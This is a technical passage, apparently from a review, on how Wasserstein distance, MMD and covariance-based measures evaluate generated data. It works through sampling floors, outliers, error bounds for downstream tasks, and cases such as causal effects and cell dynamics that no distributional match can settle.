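Dudley showed in the 1960s that if the data have a density on a bounded region of d-dimensional space, with d greater than 2, the expected W1 between the distribution and a sample of n points shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, extend the result to W2 and other Wasserstein distances when the dimension is high enough. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013) gives bounds that hold at any sample size and do not require a bounded region.

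At this rate, halving the error takes 2^d times as many points, which is about a million times as many in 20 dimensions and about 10¹⁵ in 50. Halving the error of MMD takes four times as many points in any dimension.

With real data, the error in the estimated Wasserstein distance may shrink faster as the sample grows than the number of variables suggests. Weed and Bach show that the rate depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, which is smaller than the number of variables when the data lie near a lower-dimensional surface. The error can also fall faster at smaller sample sizes than it does in the long run.

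Even the intrinsic dimension can be too high for samples to give an accurate estimate. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, cite estimates of around 20 for two standard image collections. They measured W1 between pairs of samples from the same 20-dimensional standard Gaussian and found it far from zero even with 10,000 points in each sample. By extrapolation, they estimated that reducing it to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ points.

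The Sinkhorn correction does not remove this floor when ε is small. The terms it subtracts compare each sample with itself, so every point can stay in place and the transport cost is almost zero. Two separate samples share no points, so the cost of moving one to the other remains. Sextro and colleagues' fresh-sample baseline is therefore far above zero even though they use the corrected version.

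A larger ε reduces the sampling error. Genevay and colleagues prove that the error of the Sinkhorn version shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for MMD, but with a constant that grows as ε gets smaller. When Stanczuk and colleagues repeated their experiment with ε = 100, the distance was already close to zero at 500 points, but it was no longer a good approximation to the Wasserstein distance.

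The full Wasserstein distance can miss differences between distributions because its estimate is above zero even for two samples from the same distribution. Kansal and colleagues removed the tail of the mass distribution from a set of simulated jets and compared the altered jets with the originals on the 36 physical features. The full Wasserstein distance was 0.016, no higher than the 0.02 it gave for unaltered jets. The Gaussian formula detected the change at 66 times its sampling error. It was the most sensitive metric for every alteration they made to the jets, even though it compares only means and covariances.

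### The reward for predicting the mean

The sampling floor can change how models rank because it adds less to the scores of models whose samples vary less. As a result, a bad model can score better than the true distribution.

Suppose we draw 200 real points from a standard Gaussian in 50 dimensions and compare them with the outputs of two models. The perfect model produces 200 fresh draws from the same Gaussian. The collapsed model outputs the mean, a vector of zeros, 200 times. The true W2² is 0 for the perfect model and 50 for the collapsed one.

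The collapsed model also scores about 50 on the samples, because every real point is matched to zero, and its squared distance from zero is the sum of 50 squared coordinates that average 1 each.

The perfect model scores worse than the collapsed one. The squared distance between a real point and a random fresh draw averages 100, because both points vary around the mean and their variances add. Its standard deviation is about 17, and the smallest of 200 such distances is typically about 2.4 standard deviations below the average, or roughly 58. This approximation favours the perfect model, because a W2 pairing can use each fresh draw only once and so cannot give every real point its nearest neighbour. The perfect model therefore scores at least about 58. By the same approximation, each sample would need around 2,000 points before even the nearest fresh draw was as close as the mean.

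The best score goes to neither model. Suppose a third model multiplies every fresh draw y by a factor s, which shrinks the cloud towards zero. Expanding ‖x − sy‖² and averaging over the best pairing gives

50 + 50s² − 2sG,

where G is the average inner product x·y between paired points. The perfect model has s = 1 and a score of at least 58, so G is at most 21. The formula is smallest at s = G/50, which is at most 0.42. In this example, choosing the model with the lowest W2 would therefore favour one with less than half the true spread. Such a model would badly understate how often extreme values occur.

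Stanczuk and colleagues found the same reversal with W1. For standard Gaussians in more than about 15 dimensions, copies of the mean scored better on average than fresh samples. They also compared celebrity photographs pixel by pixel. A batch that repeated the average face had a distance of 47.91 from real photographs, and a batch of blurry faces, each the centre of a cluster of similar images, had a distance of 39.44. Other real photographs were farther away than both batches.

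They also prove that, among all distributions on k points, k such cluster centres have the smallest W1 distance from the full dataset. When they trained generators to minimise a Sinkhorn divergence between batches, the resulting faces were blurry and lacked variety at every ε they tried, from 0.01 to 100. They attribute much of this to pixel-by-pixel distance, since the higher values of ε largely remove the sampling floor. Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two photographs look alike.

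Comparing the model's W2 with a baseline, the W2 of a fresh sample from the true distribution, reveals the problem. No model can be closer to the true distribution than that distribution is to itself, so a W2 well below the baseline is a sign that the model's samples vary too little.

Other metrics rank the two models in the 50-dimensional example correctly. The Gaussian formula gives about 7 for the fresh draws and about 50 for the copies of the mean. It separates them because it compares the spread of each sample as a whole instead of pairing individual points. The unbiased estimate of squared MMD, with σ² = 50, averages 0 for the fresh draws and 0.16 for the copies.

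### Distant outliers

W2 and MMD also differ in how they treat a few very distant points. In W2, a point's contribution grows with the square of the distance it is moved, without limit. A Gaussian kernel is bounded, so once two points are several bandwidths apart, moving them further apart barely changes the kernel's value.

Suppose the real data follow a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, and a model reproduces it except that 1% of its output is shifted up by a distance R. The MMD column uses σ = 1.

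| Shift R | W1 | W2 | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 | 9.7 | 0.0001 |

The W2 for R = 100 is about what it would be if the model had shifted all its output by 9.7 standard deviations. Squared MMD is the same in both rows and well below its sampling noise, which is about 0.0008 with 1,000 items in each sample. An evaluator using MMD would probably not notice the outliers.

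Which behaviour is better depends on how the data will be used. If an analyst will compute averages or fit a least-squares regression, having 1% of values 100 standard deviations from the mean would ruin the result, so a large increase in W2 is appropriate. If the analyst will use medians or discard impossible values first, the outliers do little harm, and judging by W2 may lead to rejecting a model that is otherwise very good.

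MMD ignores distant outliers only when its kernel is bounded. KID's cubic kernel is unbounded, so as an outlier moves away, its effect on squared MMD eventually grows with the sixth power of the distance, much faster than its effect on W2². Kansal and colleagues used kernels of this type and found the results so sensitive to outliers that they reported the median of ten measurements instead of the mean.

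## What a small distance guarantees about a task

Anyone who picks a model by its MMD or W2 relies on an argument: the distance is small, so the answer to the user's question must be nearly right. That is safe at a true distance of zero, but at the non-zero distances of actual models the argument needs four premises:

1. The true distance is small, as well as its estimate from samples, and it covers every variable that the task involves.
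2. The task quantity is the average of some function f over the data, or follows smoothly from a few such averages.
3. The function f changes slowly enough for the distance to limit the error in its average.
4. That limit is smaller than the error the user can accept.

If all four conditions hold, the conclusion follows. Some quantities, such as the causal effect of a treatment, may depend on more than the compared distributions, in which case no distance between those distributions is enough.

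### From a distance to a limit on the error

The proof uses a family of distances called integral probability metrics. Each compares the averages of many functions and takes the largest gap:

D_F(P, Q) = max over f in F of |E f(x) − E f(y)|,

where x comes from P, y comes from Q, and F is a chosen class of functions. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, list the classes behind the common metrics:

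| Functions in F | Metric |
|---|---|
| Kernel norm at most 1 | MMD |
| Steepness at most 1 | W1 |
| Steps that drop from 1 to 0 at some threshold | Kolmogorov distance |
| Any values between −1 and 1 | Total variation distance |

The steepness of a function f, or its Lipschitz constant L, is the largest change in f per unit of distance. The kernel norm ‖f‖, which appears in the definition of MMD, measures the function's size and roughness. For a function made of bumps, f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(cᵢ, x), the squared norm is Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ), so a single Gaussian bump of height 1 has norm 1.

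Most functions of interest have a norm or steepness other than 1. Rescaling them to fit the class gives two bounds:

|E f(x) − E f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖ · MMD(P, Q),

|E f(x) − E f(y)| ≤ L · W1(P, Q) ≤ L · W2(P, Q).

The kernel bound holds because the average of f under P is the inner product of f with the kernel mean μ_P. The error is therefore the inner product of f with μ_P − μ_Q, which cannot exceed the product of their norms. The Wasserstein bound follows from writing the error as the average of f(x) − f(y) over pairs (x, y) drawn from a coupling of P and Q. Each difference has size at most L‖x − y‖, so the error is at most L times the average distance between x and y. The coupling that minimizes this distance gives the bound L · W1.

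The two bounds cover different quantities. Income has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so if W1 is 500 dollars, the average income is off by at most 500 dollars. With a Gaussian kernel, every function with a finite norm is bounded. Income can grow without limit, so it has no finite norm, and even a very small Gaussian-kernel MMD does not limit the error in average income. The model that shifted 1% of its output by 100 standard deviations had a squared MMD of 0.0001, but its mean was off by one standard deviation.

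A small W1 guarantees a small MMD, since MMD with a Gaussian kernel is at most W1/σ. The reverse guarantee is weak in high dimensions. *Embedding large subsets of Wasserstein spaces into Banach spaces* (2026) illustrates this by comparing how fast the two distances between a distribution and a sample from it shrink as the sample grows. At those rates, the Wasserstein distance in d dimensions is roughly MMD to the power 2/d. In 50 dimensions, an MMD of 0.01 would go with a Wasserstein distance of about 0.8, up to a constant factor. *Which Spaces can be Embedded in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces?* (2023) addresses when MMD can control another integral probability metric. The functions that define the other metric must lie within the kernel's space.

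### Steep functions and jumps

Sriperumbudur and colleagues constructed distributions that differ only in fine detail by multiplying a smooth density by 1 + ½ sin(νπx). This adds ripples that become narrower as ν grows but stay just as tall. Their estimate of squared MMD from 1,000 samples, averaged over 100 repetitions, fell towards zero as the ripples narrowed.

For a Gaussian of variance 2 and a ripple with ν = 2, the MMD between the smooth and rippled distributions is only 0.0025 with the Gaussian kernel used by Sriperumbudur and colleagues, and W1 is about 0.05. But about 66% of the rippled data fall in the first half of a unit interval (between 3 and 3.5, say, rather than between 3.5 and 4), compared with 50% of the smooth data. An analyst who used the smooth model to study how people round the numbers they report would get a badly wrong answer. Sriperumbudur and colleagues also prove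 that, under fairly general conditions on the kernel, different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD while the averages of some bounded function still differ clearly.

Neither the Wasserstein bound nor the MMD bound applies directly to the share of patients above a cut-off. That share is the average of a function that equals 1 above the cut-off and 0 below it. Because the function jumps at the cut-off, it has no finite Lipschitz constant and is not in the Gaussian kernel's space, which contains only continuous functions.

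A weaker guarantee is available if the real data are spread smoothly. Replace the jump with a ramp of width h, whose steepness is 1/h. The average of the ramp is off by at most W1/h, and using a ramp instead of a jump adds an error of at most Mh/2, where M is the highest value of the real density. Choosing the best h gives

error in the share above the threshold ≤ √(2M · W1).

For a standard Gaussian, M is about 0.4, so a W1 of 0.01 guarantees the share only to within 9 percentage points. Because the bound grows with the square root of W1, a guarantee of 1 percentage point needs a W1 of about 0.000125.

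This guarantee also fails when many real values are exactly at the threshold. For example, a laboratory may record 0 for every patient whose biomarker is undetectable. A model that outputs 0.001 for those patients and is otherwise exact has a W2 of at most 0.001. But anyone who counts the model's values above zero will conclude that every patient has the biomarker.

Small errors can also change a ranking. If two treatments have mean outcomes of 1.00 and 1.01, overestimating the first by 0.006 and underestimating the second by 0.006 reverses their order.

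The result of a significance test changes abruptly at its critical value and also depends on the sample size. Suppose a model wrongly raises one gene's expression by 0.01 standard deviations and gets everything else right, so W2 is 0.01. A test flags this gene hardly more often than it would by chance with 200 cells per group, but almost every time with 400,000 generated cells per group, even though the distance between the distributions is the same.

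### A better score with the wrong slope

Regression slopes involve no jump, but two models can still be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose the real data are two jointly Gaussian variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation 0.2. Model A gives them a correlation of −0.2. Model B has the right correlation but adds 0.3 to the first variable. The task is to estimate the slope of the second variable on the first.

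Start with W2 for model A. The real data have variance 1.2 in the direction where both variables rise together and 0.8 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. Model A swaps these two variances. The Gaussian formula gives

W2² = 2(√1.2 − √0.8)² = 0.081,

so W2 is 0.284. Model B is a pure shift, so its W2 is 0.300.

For squared MMD with σ = 1, the average similarity within the real data and within each model is 1/√(3.4 × 2.6) = 0.3363. Between the real data and model A, it is 1/3, so squared MMD is 2(0.3363 − 0.3333) = 0.0060. Between the real data and model B, it is 0.3363 × exp(−0.0153) = 0.3312, so squared MMD is 0.0102.

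| Model | W2 | Squared MMD | Slope (real value 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correlation reversed | 0.284 | 0.0060 | −0.2 |
| B: first variable shifted | 0.300 | 0.0102 | 0.2 |

Both metrics rank A first, even though A's slope has the wrong sign and B's is exact. MMD does so at every Gaussian bandwidth. These distances are exact, not estimated from samples, so more data would not change the ranking.

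The mistake would also matter for prediction. On new real data, a line fitted to the real data has a mean squared error of 0.960, the line from model B has an error of 0.964, and the line from model A has an error of 1.12. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1.00, so A's line predicts worse than ignoring the first variable. However, model A is the better choice for a user who wants the mean of the first variable, which A gets right and B misses by 0.3.

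The slope is a covariance divided by a variance, and the covariance is the average of a product once the variables have mean 0. A product gets steeper without limit away from the origin, so the Lipschitz bound does not apply. There is another bound for this case. If a coupling moves (x₁, x₂) to (y₁, y₂), the product changes by

x₁x₂ − y₁y₂ = x₁(x₂ − y₂) + y₂(x₁ − y₁).

When every variable has mean 0 and variance 1 under both distributions, the error in the covariance is at most √2 · W2. Model A's error of 0.4 is very close to its bound of 0.402. The bound guarantees the right sign for a correlation of 0.2 only if W2 is below 0.141.

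Measured distances are often far above that. The fresh-sample baseline of Sextro and colleagues, which compares real data with real data, is probably a squared distance. If so, it corresponds to a W2 of about 3.1, and the bound on the error in a covariance is 4.4. Two covariances between variables of variance 1 can't differ by more than 2, so the bound rules out nothing.

The bounds are worst cases, so a model may do much better than they guarantee. In model A, the whole distance comes from error in the one relationship the user needs. If the same distance were spread over many harmless errors, the slope could be almost right. A user who sees only the distance cannot tell which case applies.

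### A rare event that disappears

An error can also be small in absolute terms but total for the user. Let 1% of the real data have the value 10 and the rest the value 0, and let a model output 0 every time. With σ = 1, the similarity between 0 and 10 is practically zero, so

MMD = √(0.01² × (1 + 1)) = 0.014.

W2 is √(0.01 × 10²) = 1. The model's probability for the event is zero.

The kernel bound still holds in this example. A bump of height 1 centred on 10 averages 0.01 in the real data and 0 in the model, and the difference is below the bound of 0.014. An error of 0.01 is tolerable for a common outcome, but for an event that occurs 1% of the time, it is the event's whole probability. If that event is a fatal side effect, the model omits the risk that the user most needs to know about.

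W2 does rise noticeably, but no more than it does for a model that adds 1 to every real value:

| Model | MMD | W2 | Chance of a value above 5 (real chance 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the event | 0.014 | 1 | 0 |
| Adds 1 to every value | 0.88 | 1 | 1% |

MMD is much lower for the model that omits the event. In practice the estimates can be worse, because more than a third of samples of 100 real items don't contain the event.

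Sriperumbudur and colleagues give a general form of this example, in which a fraction 1/n of the data has the value n and the rest is 0. The W1 distance between this distribution and one entirely at 0 is 1 for every n, but MMD with a Gaussian kernel goes to zero as n grows, even though the rare value becomes more extreme.

In forecast evaluation, a proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecast is the true distribution. Squared MMD measures, up to a constant factor, how far a forecast's expected value under one such score falls short of the best possible. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that, whichever proper scoring rule is used, a forecast can come arbitrarily close to the best expected score and still have the wrong tail.

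The proof concerns properties for which a mixture of two distributions takes the larger of the two values. Tail heaviness is one such property, because any share of the heavier-tailed distribution, however small, eventually dominates the extremes. For example, mix 99.9% of a standard Gaussian with 0.1% of a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. The MMD between the mixture and the pure Gaussian is at most 0.0014, but a value above 6 is about 50,000 times as likely under the mixture. The true W2 distance is infinite because the Cauchy distribution has no finite variance, although any estimate from samples is finite.

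*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) suggests using several scores together as a possible way around this result. The altered forecast is close to the best value on one chosen score but may be far from the best on another, so the combination could reveal the wrong tail. Even with a suitable score, judging rare events can take large samples, as *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes.

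### When the distance covers only single variables

The first step of the argument can also fail if the evaluator computes the distance for each variable separately. Model A in the slope example then gets a perfect score of zero.

Riasat (2026), in *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails*, studies this failure and proposes comparing covariance matrices directly. The measure is

D_Σ = ‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖_F,

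the square root of the sum of squared differences between matching entries. Riasat proves three results about it.

The first is that two distributions can agree on every marginal while D_Σ is arbitrarily large. A pair of Gaussians with opposite correlations, like the real data and model A, shows this. Riasat acknowledges that part of the unlimited growth in D_Σ comes only from increasing the variances. A version that compares correlation matrices avoids that problem.

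The second result is for regression with one predictor. If each variable has the same variance under P as under Q, the error in the slope is exactly D_Σ/(√2 σ_X²), where σ_X² is the variance of the predictor. For model A, D_Σ is 0.566, so the formula gives 0.4, which matches the actual error.

The third concerns principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Let γ be the gap between the variance along the last direction kept and the variance along the next one. If D_Σ is below γ, the sine of the largest angle between the real and the generated directions is at most 2D_Σ/γ. When γ is small, a slight error can swap two directions with nearly equal variance.

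Riasat then tested four generators on two large datasets. The first dataset was Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing, reduced here to their 50 main directions of variation. One of its two generators was a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses each picture into a few random numbers and reconstructs the picture from them. The other was a Gaussian fitted to the mean and covariance of the reduced data.

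The second dataset held the activity of the 100 most variable genes in 1,111 breast tumours. One simulator, Splatter, generates each gene's activity without modelling its links to other genes. The other, Poisson thinning, randomly subsamples the real counts in each tumour, which keeps most of those links.

In the table, the Kolmogorov distance is the median over single variables, and the gap is the one after the first direction.

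| Generator | Kolmogorov distance | D_Σ | D_Σ ÷ gap | Sine of angle, first direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, clothing | 0.090 | 4.92 | 0.64 | 0.194 |
| Fitted Gaussian, clothing | 0.020 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Splatter, tumours | 0.127 | 249.79 | 2.05 | 0.999 |
| Poisson thinning, tumours | 0.110 | 88.35 | 0.73 | 0.210 |

(The paper mostly prints 1.53 for the last ratio, but dividing 88.35 by its gap of 121.67 gives 0.73.)

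The tumour results are more informative. The two simulators perform almost equally well on single genes, so a researcher who checked only the histograms would have little reason to prefer either. But Splatter's main direction is nearly perpendicular to the real one. When Riasat regressed one gene on each of nine others, at least five of Splatter's nine slopes had the wrong sign, compared with at most two for Poisson thinning.

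The clothing experiment gives less support because even the single-variable distance favours the fitted Gaussian, by a factor of more than four. The real regression slopes are practically zero, as they must be between principal components, so the VAE's reversal of several signs means little. The size of its errors is more informative, since its slopes run from −0.35 to 0.66. In both experiments the better generator keeps the real covariance by design, so its advantage on a covariance measure is expected.

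Riasat also computed MMD on all 100 genes together, with a Gaussian kernel and the median bandwidth. Splatter scored 0.338 and Poisson thinning 0.09. Riasat calls this separation modest and objects that MMD gives no threshold beyond which a regression or a principal component analysis becomes unreliable. But the values differ almost fourfold, and picking the simulator with the lower joint MMD would have been the correct choice. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against checking variables one at a time, but it gives no reason to think that joint MMD ranks these simulators wrongly.

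The proposed threshold also has problems. Riasat treats the ratio of D_Σ to the gap γ as safe below 1, but the bound on the sine of the angle is 2D_Σ/γ. Since no sine exceeds 1, the bound limits the angle only when the ratio is below 0.5. In a third test, on 113 samples of gene activity from a study of Alzheimer's disease, a generator that drew all 50 genes independently had a ratio of 0.18. Its first direction was nearly right, with a sine of 0.07, but the sine for the first five directions together was 0.9997, so at least one of them was almost completely wrong. Riasat regards this dataset as too small for precise estimates, but the result still shows that a ratio based on the first gap can look safe for a generator that reproduces no relationships between genes.

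Covariance also captures only part of the dependence between variables. Riasat gives two distributions with identical marginals and the same dependence parameter, one of which produces joint extremes far more often than the other. An investor who needs to know the probability that two assets crash together would have to measure it separately.

### When a large distance does no harm

A model with a worse score can be better for a task. On the clothing pictures, the VAE had an FID of 72 and the fitted Gaussian 192. FID, which compares Inception features, therefore clearly favours the VAE, but the Gaussian's principal components are far more accurate. In the slope example, shifting the first variable in model B by 3 instead of 0.3 raises W2 tenfold, to 3, and the slope is still exact.

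Xu, Sun and Cheng (2023), in *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation*, study when this happens for classifiers. In one of their examples, each item has a single feature x between −1 and 1. In both the real and the synthetic data, the label is positive with probability 4/5 if x is above zero and 1/5 otherwise. But with one choice of their parameter, x is above zero for 90% of real items and only 10% of synthetic ones, and W1 between the two feature distributions is 0.8, on a range 2 units wide.

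The best classifier for both datasets predicts positive when x is above zero. It errs on 20% of real items whether it is learned from the real or the synthetic data, so the large distance between the datasets does not reduce its accuracy. The same synthetic data would be useless for estimating how common positive labels are, since 74% of the real labels are positive and only 26% of the synthetic ones are.

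Synthetic data can also have the wrong label probabilities. If an item has a 0.9 chance of a positive label in the real data and a 0.6 chance in the synthetic data, the best prediction is positive in both cases. The error doesn't affect a classifier that only has to choose a label, but it would mislead a doctor who needs the probability.

Xu and colleagues prove a bound that covers both cases. Let η(x) be the real chance of a positive label and η̃(x) the synthetic one. With unlimited data, the extra error from training on synthetic data is at most

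2D_K + 4Λ‖η̃ − η‖ + 4Υ.

D_K is an integral probability metric between the real and synthetic features, over a class K of two functions. Λ is the probability that the best classifier of the chosen type disagrees with the ideal classifier, on either the real or the synthetic data, whichever gives the larger value. Υ includes errors in the label probabilities only where they change the ideal prediction.

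All three terms are zero if the chosen type of classifier includes the ideal one and the most likely label for every x is the same in the synthetic data as in the real data. The synthetic features can then be distributed very differently from the real ones without reducing task performance. MMD and W1 compare averages over a huge class of functions, but this task only requires the averages of two functions to match.

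The conditions are hard to meet. If the true boundary between the classes is curved and the classifier can only fit a straight line, the best line depends on where the items lie, so the distribution of features matters again. The synthetic data must also reach every region where real items occur, or the classifier has nothing to learn from there. With limited data, sparse coverage of a region can also hurt the classifier's performance.

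Xu and colleagues add that ranking classifiers requires a less exact match between synthetic and real data than training them does. If one classifier is much better than another on real data, synthetic data can still rank them correctly even when both perform worse after training on it. When their performance on real data is similar, a smaller mismatch is enough to reverse the ranking.

In their own simulation, distance and task performance agreed. They generated items with four features, trained four generative models on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 of them, and repeated this 100 times. For each model they measured how much accuracy a linear classifier and a decision tree lost by training on synthetic data. They also computed the Kolmogorov and energy distances, averaged over single features. Larger training sets tended to reduce both the distances and the losses. Although the averaged distances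 don't measure any relationship between features, the model with the smallest distances, a Gaussian copula, also had the smallest loss.

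## Quantities that matching distributions cannot settle

Even an exact match does not determine some task quantities, because the distributions that the evaluator compares are consistent with several answers. For other quantities, the error bounds tighten as the distance shrinks, so a good enough fit eventually gives the right answer.

Statisticians call this a failure of identification. A set of distributions identifies a quantity if every process that could produce those distributions gives the quantity the same value. For example, the joint distribution of two columns in a table identifies the correlation between them, but their separate histograms do not. If an estimate could still be wrong with unlimited data and a distance of zero, the problem is a failure of identification rather than an imperfect fit.

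### Cause and effect

Suppose a researcher has recorded two variables, X and Y, and two processes could have produced them:

- X causes Y: X comes from a standard Gaussian, and Y = 0.8X + 0.6·noise.
- Y causes X: Y comes from a standard Gaussian, and X = 0.8Y + 0.6·noise.

The noise is an independent standard Gaussian. In both processes, each variable has mean 0 and variance 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and the correlation is 0.8. Gaussian distributions with the same means and covariances are identical, so W2, MMD and every other distributional metric between the two processes are zero.

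The processes respond differently to an intervention. Setting X to 1 replaces the equation for X with that value and leaves the equation for Y unchanged. The mean of Y becomes 0.8 if X causes Y, but stays at 0 if Y causes X, because changing X then has no effect on Y.

When two variables share a hidden cause, their joint distribution can be consistent with any effect of one on the other. Let U be the severity of a patient's illness, X the dose of a drug and Y the patient's symptoms, all measured relative to their averages. Doctors match the dose to the severity, so X = U, and the symptoms follow Y = −2X + 2.8U + 0.6·noise. Substituting X for U gives Y = 0.8X + 0.6·noise. Patients on higher doses therefore have worse symptoms, even though each unit of the drug reduces symptoms by 2.

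| Process | Mean of Y where X happens to be 1 | Mean of Y after setting X to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Y causes X | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hidden severity affects both | 0.8 | −2 |

Replacing −2 with any number c, and 2.8 with 0.8 − c, leaves the records unchanged but makes the effect c. More records would not help determine the effect, because the original and changed models give any sample exactly the same likelihood. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) notes this for a similar pair of models.

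A more powerful model would not help either. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) study neural networks built as causal models, with one network computing each variable from its causes and from random inputs. They prove that such networks can represent any causal model whose variables take finitely many values, including its response to every intervention. But they also prove that, for almost every causal model, a network can match the observed distribution exactly and still predict the effect of some intervention incorrectly. This second result does not rule out learning a particular effect from observed data.

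Learning an effect from observed data requires an assumption about the causes. If the researcher knows that X comes before Y and that they have no hidden common cause, the effect is 0.8. More generally, the researcher can draw a causal diagram of which variables directly affect others and where hidden common causes may exist. Xia and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether a diagram is enough to determine an effect and, if so, estimates it.

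An experiment can replace these assumptions and let W2 separate the models, which it could not do on the original records. Researchers can set X to 1 in a randomly chosen group and compare the measured values of Y with each model's prediction. If X causes Y, the measured Y has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, and a model with the right direction has a W2 of 0. A model in which Y causes X predicts mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its W2 is √(0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.89.

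### Movement over time

Biologists face a similar problem when they study how cells develop. Sequencing destroys the cells, so they sample different cells from the population at each of several times. They then use models to estimate how individual cells change between samples.

A population at equilibrium shows what snapshots leave out. Let x hold the activity of two genes in a cell, relative to their averages, and suppose it changes according to

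dx = −x dt + √2 dW,

where dW stands for small random changes. The pull towards the centre and the random changes balance, so a population that starts as a standard Gaussian remains one. Now add a rotation about the centre, a quarter turn every half unit of time. The cloud of cells is round, so turning it changes nothing in any snapshot. W2 between the snapshots of the two processes is zero at every time.

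An individual cell's expected future still depends on the rotation. If a cell starts at (2, 0), with the first gene high and the second average, its expected position half a unit of time later is (1.21, 0) without rotation, (0, 1.21) with anticlockwise rotation and (0, −1.21) with clockwise rotation. A biologist therefore cannot tell from the snapshots whether the second gene will be high, low or average, because each snapshot gives the distribution at one time and does not link a cell's values at different times.

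Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018), in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*, start from an equation that balances the number of cells in each small region of gene activity:

∂c/∂t = −∇·(cv) + Rc.

Here c is the density of cells, v their average velocity, and R the rate at which cells enter or leave through division, death or migration. Adding any rotation u with ∇·(cu) = 0 to v does not change the density. Weinreb and colleagues identify three other sources of ambiguity. Different guesses about where cells enter and leave can reverse the inferred direction of development. The same average flow can come from cells moving together or from cells moving in many directions. Unmeasured features, such as a cell's location in the tissue, can send cells with the same gene activity to different fates.

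To get a unique answer, they assume that a cell's measured state determines the probabilities of its future states and that there is no rotation. They also need outside estimates of R, of the amount of randomness, and of how fast the density is changing. With correct estimates, their method predicted the fates of 200 simulated cells with a correlation of about 0.96. But when the simulated genes oscillated before settling into one of two stable states, the method could not predict the fates of cells that were still oscillating.

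The assumption of no rotation can still be useful. Weinreb and colleagues used it to predict what blood-forming cells from mice turn into, then compared their predictions with earlier laboratory measurements for 12 cell types. The correlation was 0.91 after they left out one type whose earlier measurements had since come into doubt.

Many methods rule out rotation by using optimal transport, which pairs cells in successive snapshots so that the total squared distance between them is smallest, as in W2. Nguyen and Malysheva (2026) prove in *Beyond Gradient Flow* that the inferred movement then never contains rotation, whatever the true movement. In their simulation with a known rotation, optimal transport matched every snapshot to machine precision but missed the rotation entirely, and unlimited data would not have helped. The pairings can also be biologically impossible. In *ContextFlow*,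 Rathod, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2025) found that optimal transport paired inhibitory with excitatory neurons in regenerating brain tissue, although one does not turn into the other. They instead favour pairs of cells with similar surroundings, which adds biological knowledge but is still an assumption about how cells move.

### What can reveal the movement

Snapshots can reveal rotation if the same law of motion holds throughout and the population is not round, since an elongated cloud changes orientation as it turns. Guan, Janssen and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Drift, Diffusion, and Causal Structure from Temporal Snapshots*, study laws in which the average velocity is a linear function of position and the random changes have the same strength everywhere. They prove that the distributions over time identify almost every such law. The exceptions include cases where the population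 starts at equilibrium, as in the two-gene example.

Their theorem assumes continuous observation, but gaps between snapshots create another ambiguity. An ellipse looks the same after half a turn, so turns of 10 and 190 degrees produce the same before and after snapshots.

Estimating the rotation is also hard in practice. Nguyen and Malysheva simulated a system in which one law held throughout, and took five snapshots of 40,000 points each. Their main estimator had an average error of 75% of the true rotation, whereas an estimate of zero rotation would have an error of 100%. A method that was also given the exact form of the law reduced the error to 31%. When they took the five snapshots over about a seventh of the original time, the shape of the cloud barely changed between snapshots, and the error of their estimators rose to at least 25 times the true rotation.

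Velocity measurements provide more direct evidence. RNA velocity estimates whether a gene's activity is rising or falling by comparing newly made RNA with processed RNA in the same cell. *Curly Flow Matching for Learning Non-gradient Field Dynamics* (Petrović, Atanackovic and colleagues, 2025) uses these estimates to train a model called Curly-FM. The paper tests Curly-FM on human cells as they grow and divide, and compares it with OT-CFM, which relies on optimal transport between snapshots.

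In the table, direction error is 0 if the predicted movement has the same direction as the RNA velocity, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite.

| Dimensions | W2: OT-CFM | W2: Curly-FM | Direction error: OT-CFM | Direction error: Curly-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

OT-CFM has the lower W2 in every row, but the directions it predicts are little better than random guesses. The comparison favours Curly-FM, though, because it was trained on the same velocities that are used to judge direction, and those velocities are estimates.

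A simulated fluid gives a fairer test because the identity of every particle is known. Curly-FM's predicted position was among the ten nearest neighbours of the correct particle in 52% of cases, compared with 39% for OT-CFM. Modelling the movement correctly can also lower the distributional distance. On ocean currents, Curly-FM had a much lower W1 than OT-CFM at all four times held out of training. Comparison with a snapshot from a held-out time is therefore a useful test when the population is changing, but it cannot detect rotation at equilibrium.

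Family trees of cells provide further evidence. Researchers can edit cells' DNA during development, leaving marks that descendants inherit, and use these marks to reconstruct which cells share a recent ancestor. In *Learning developmental dynamics from lineage context*, Gowri, Fishman and colleagues (2026) use trees from mouse embryos that capture about 75% of early cell divisions. They note that a model can produce the right population at every time and still completely distort the tree. They therefore train their model to match the joint distribution of pairs of sister cells as well as the distribution of single cells. Measuring the distance between distributions of sister pairs can expose errors that are missed when comparing only distributions of single cells. But the trees do not record the gene activity of ancestors, so Gowri and colleagues had to use simulated data to check the inferred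 paths directly.

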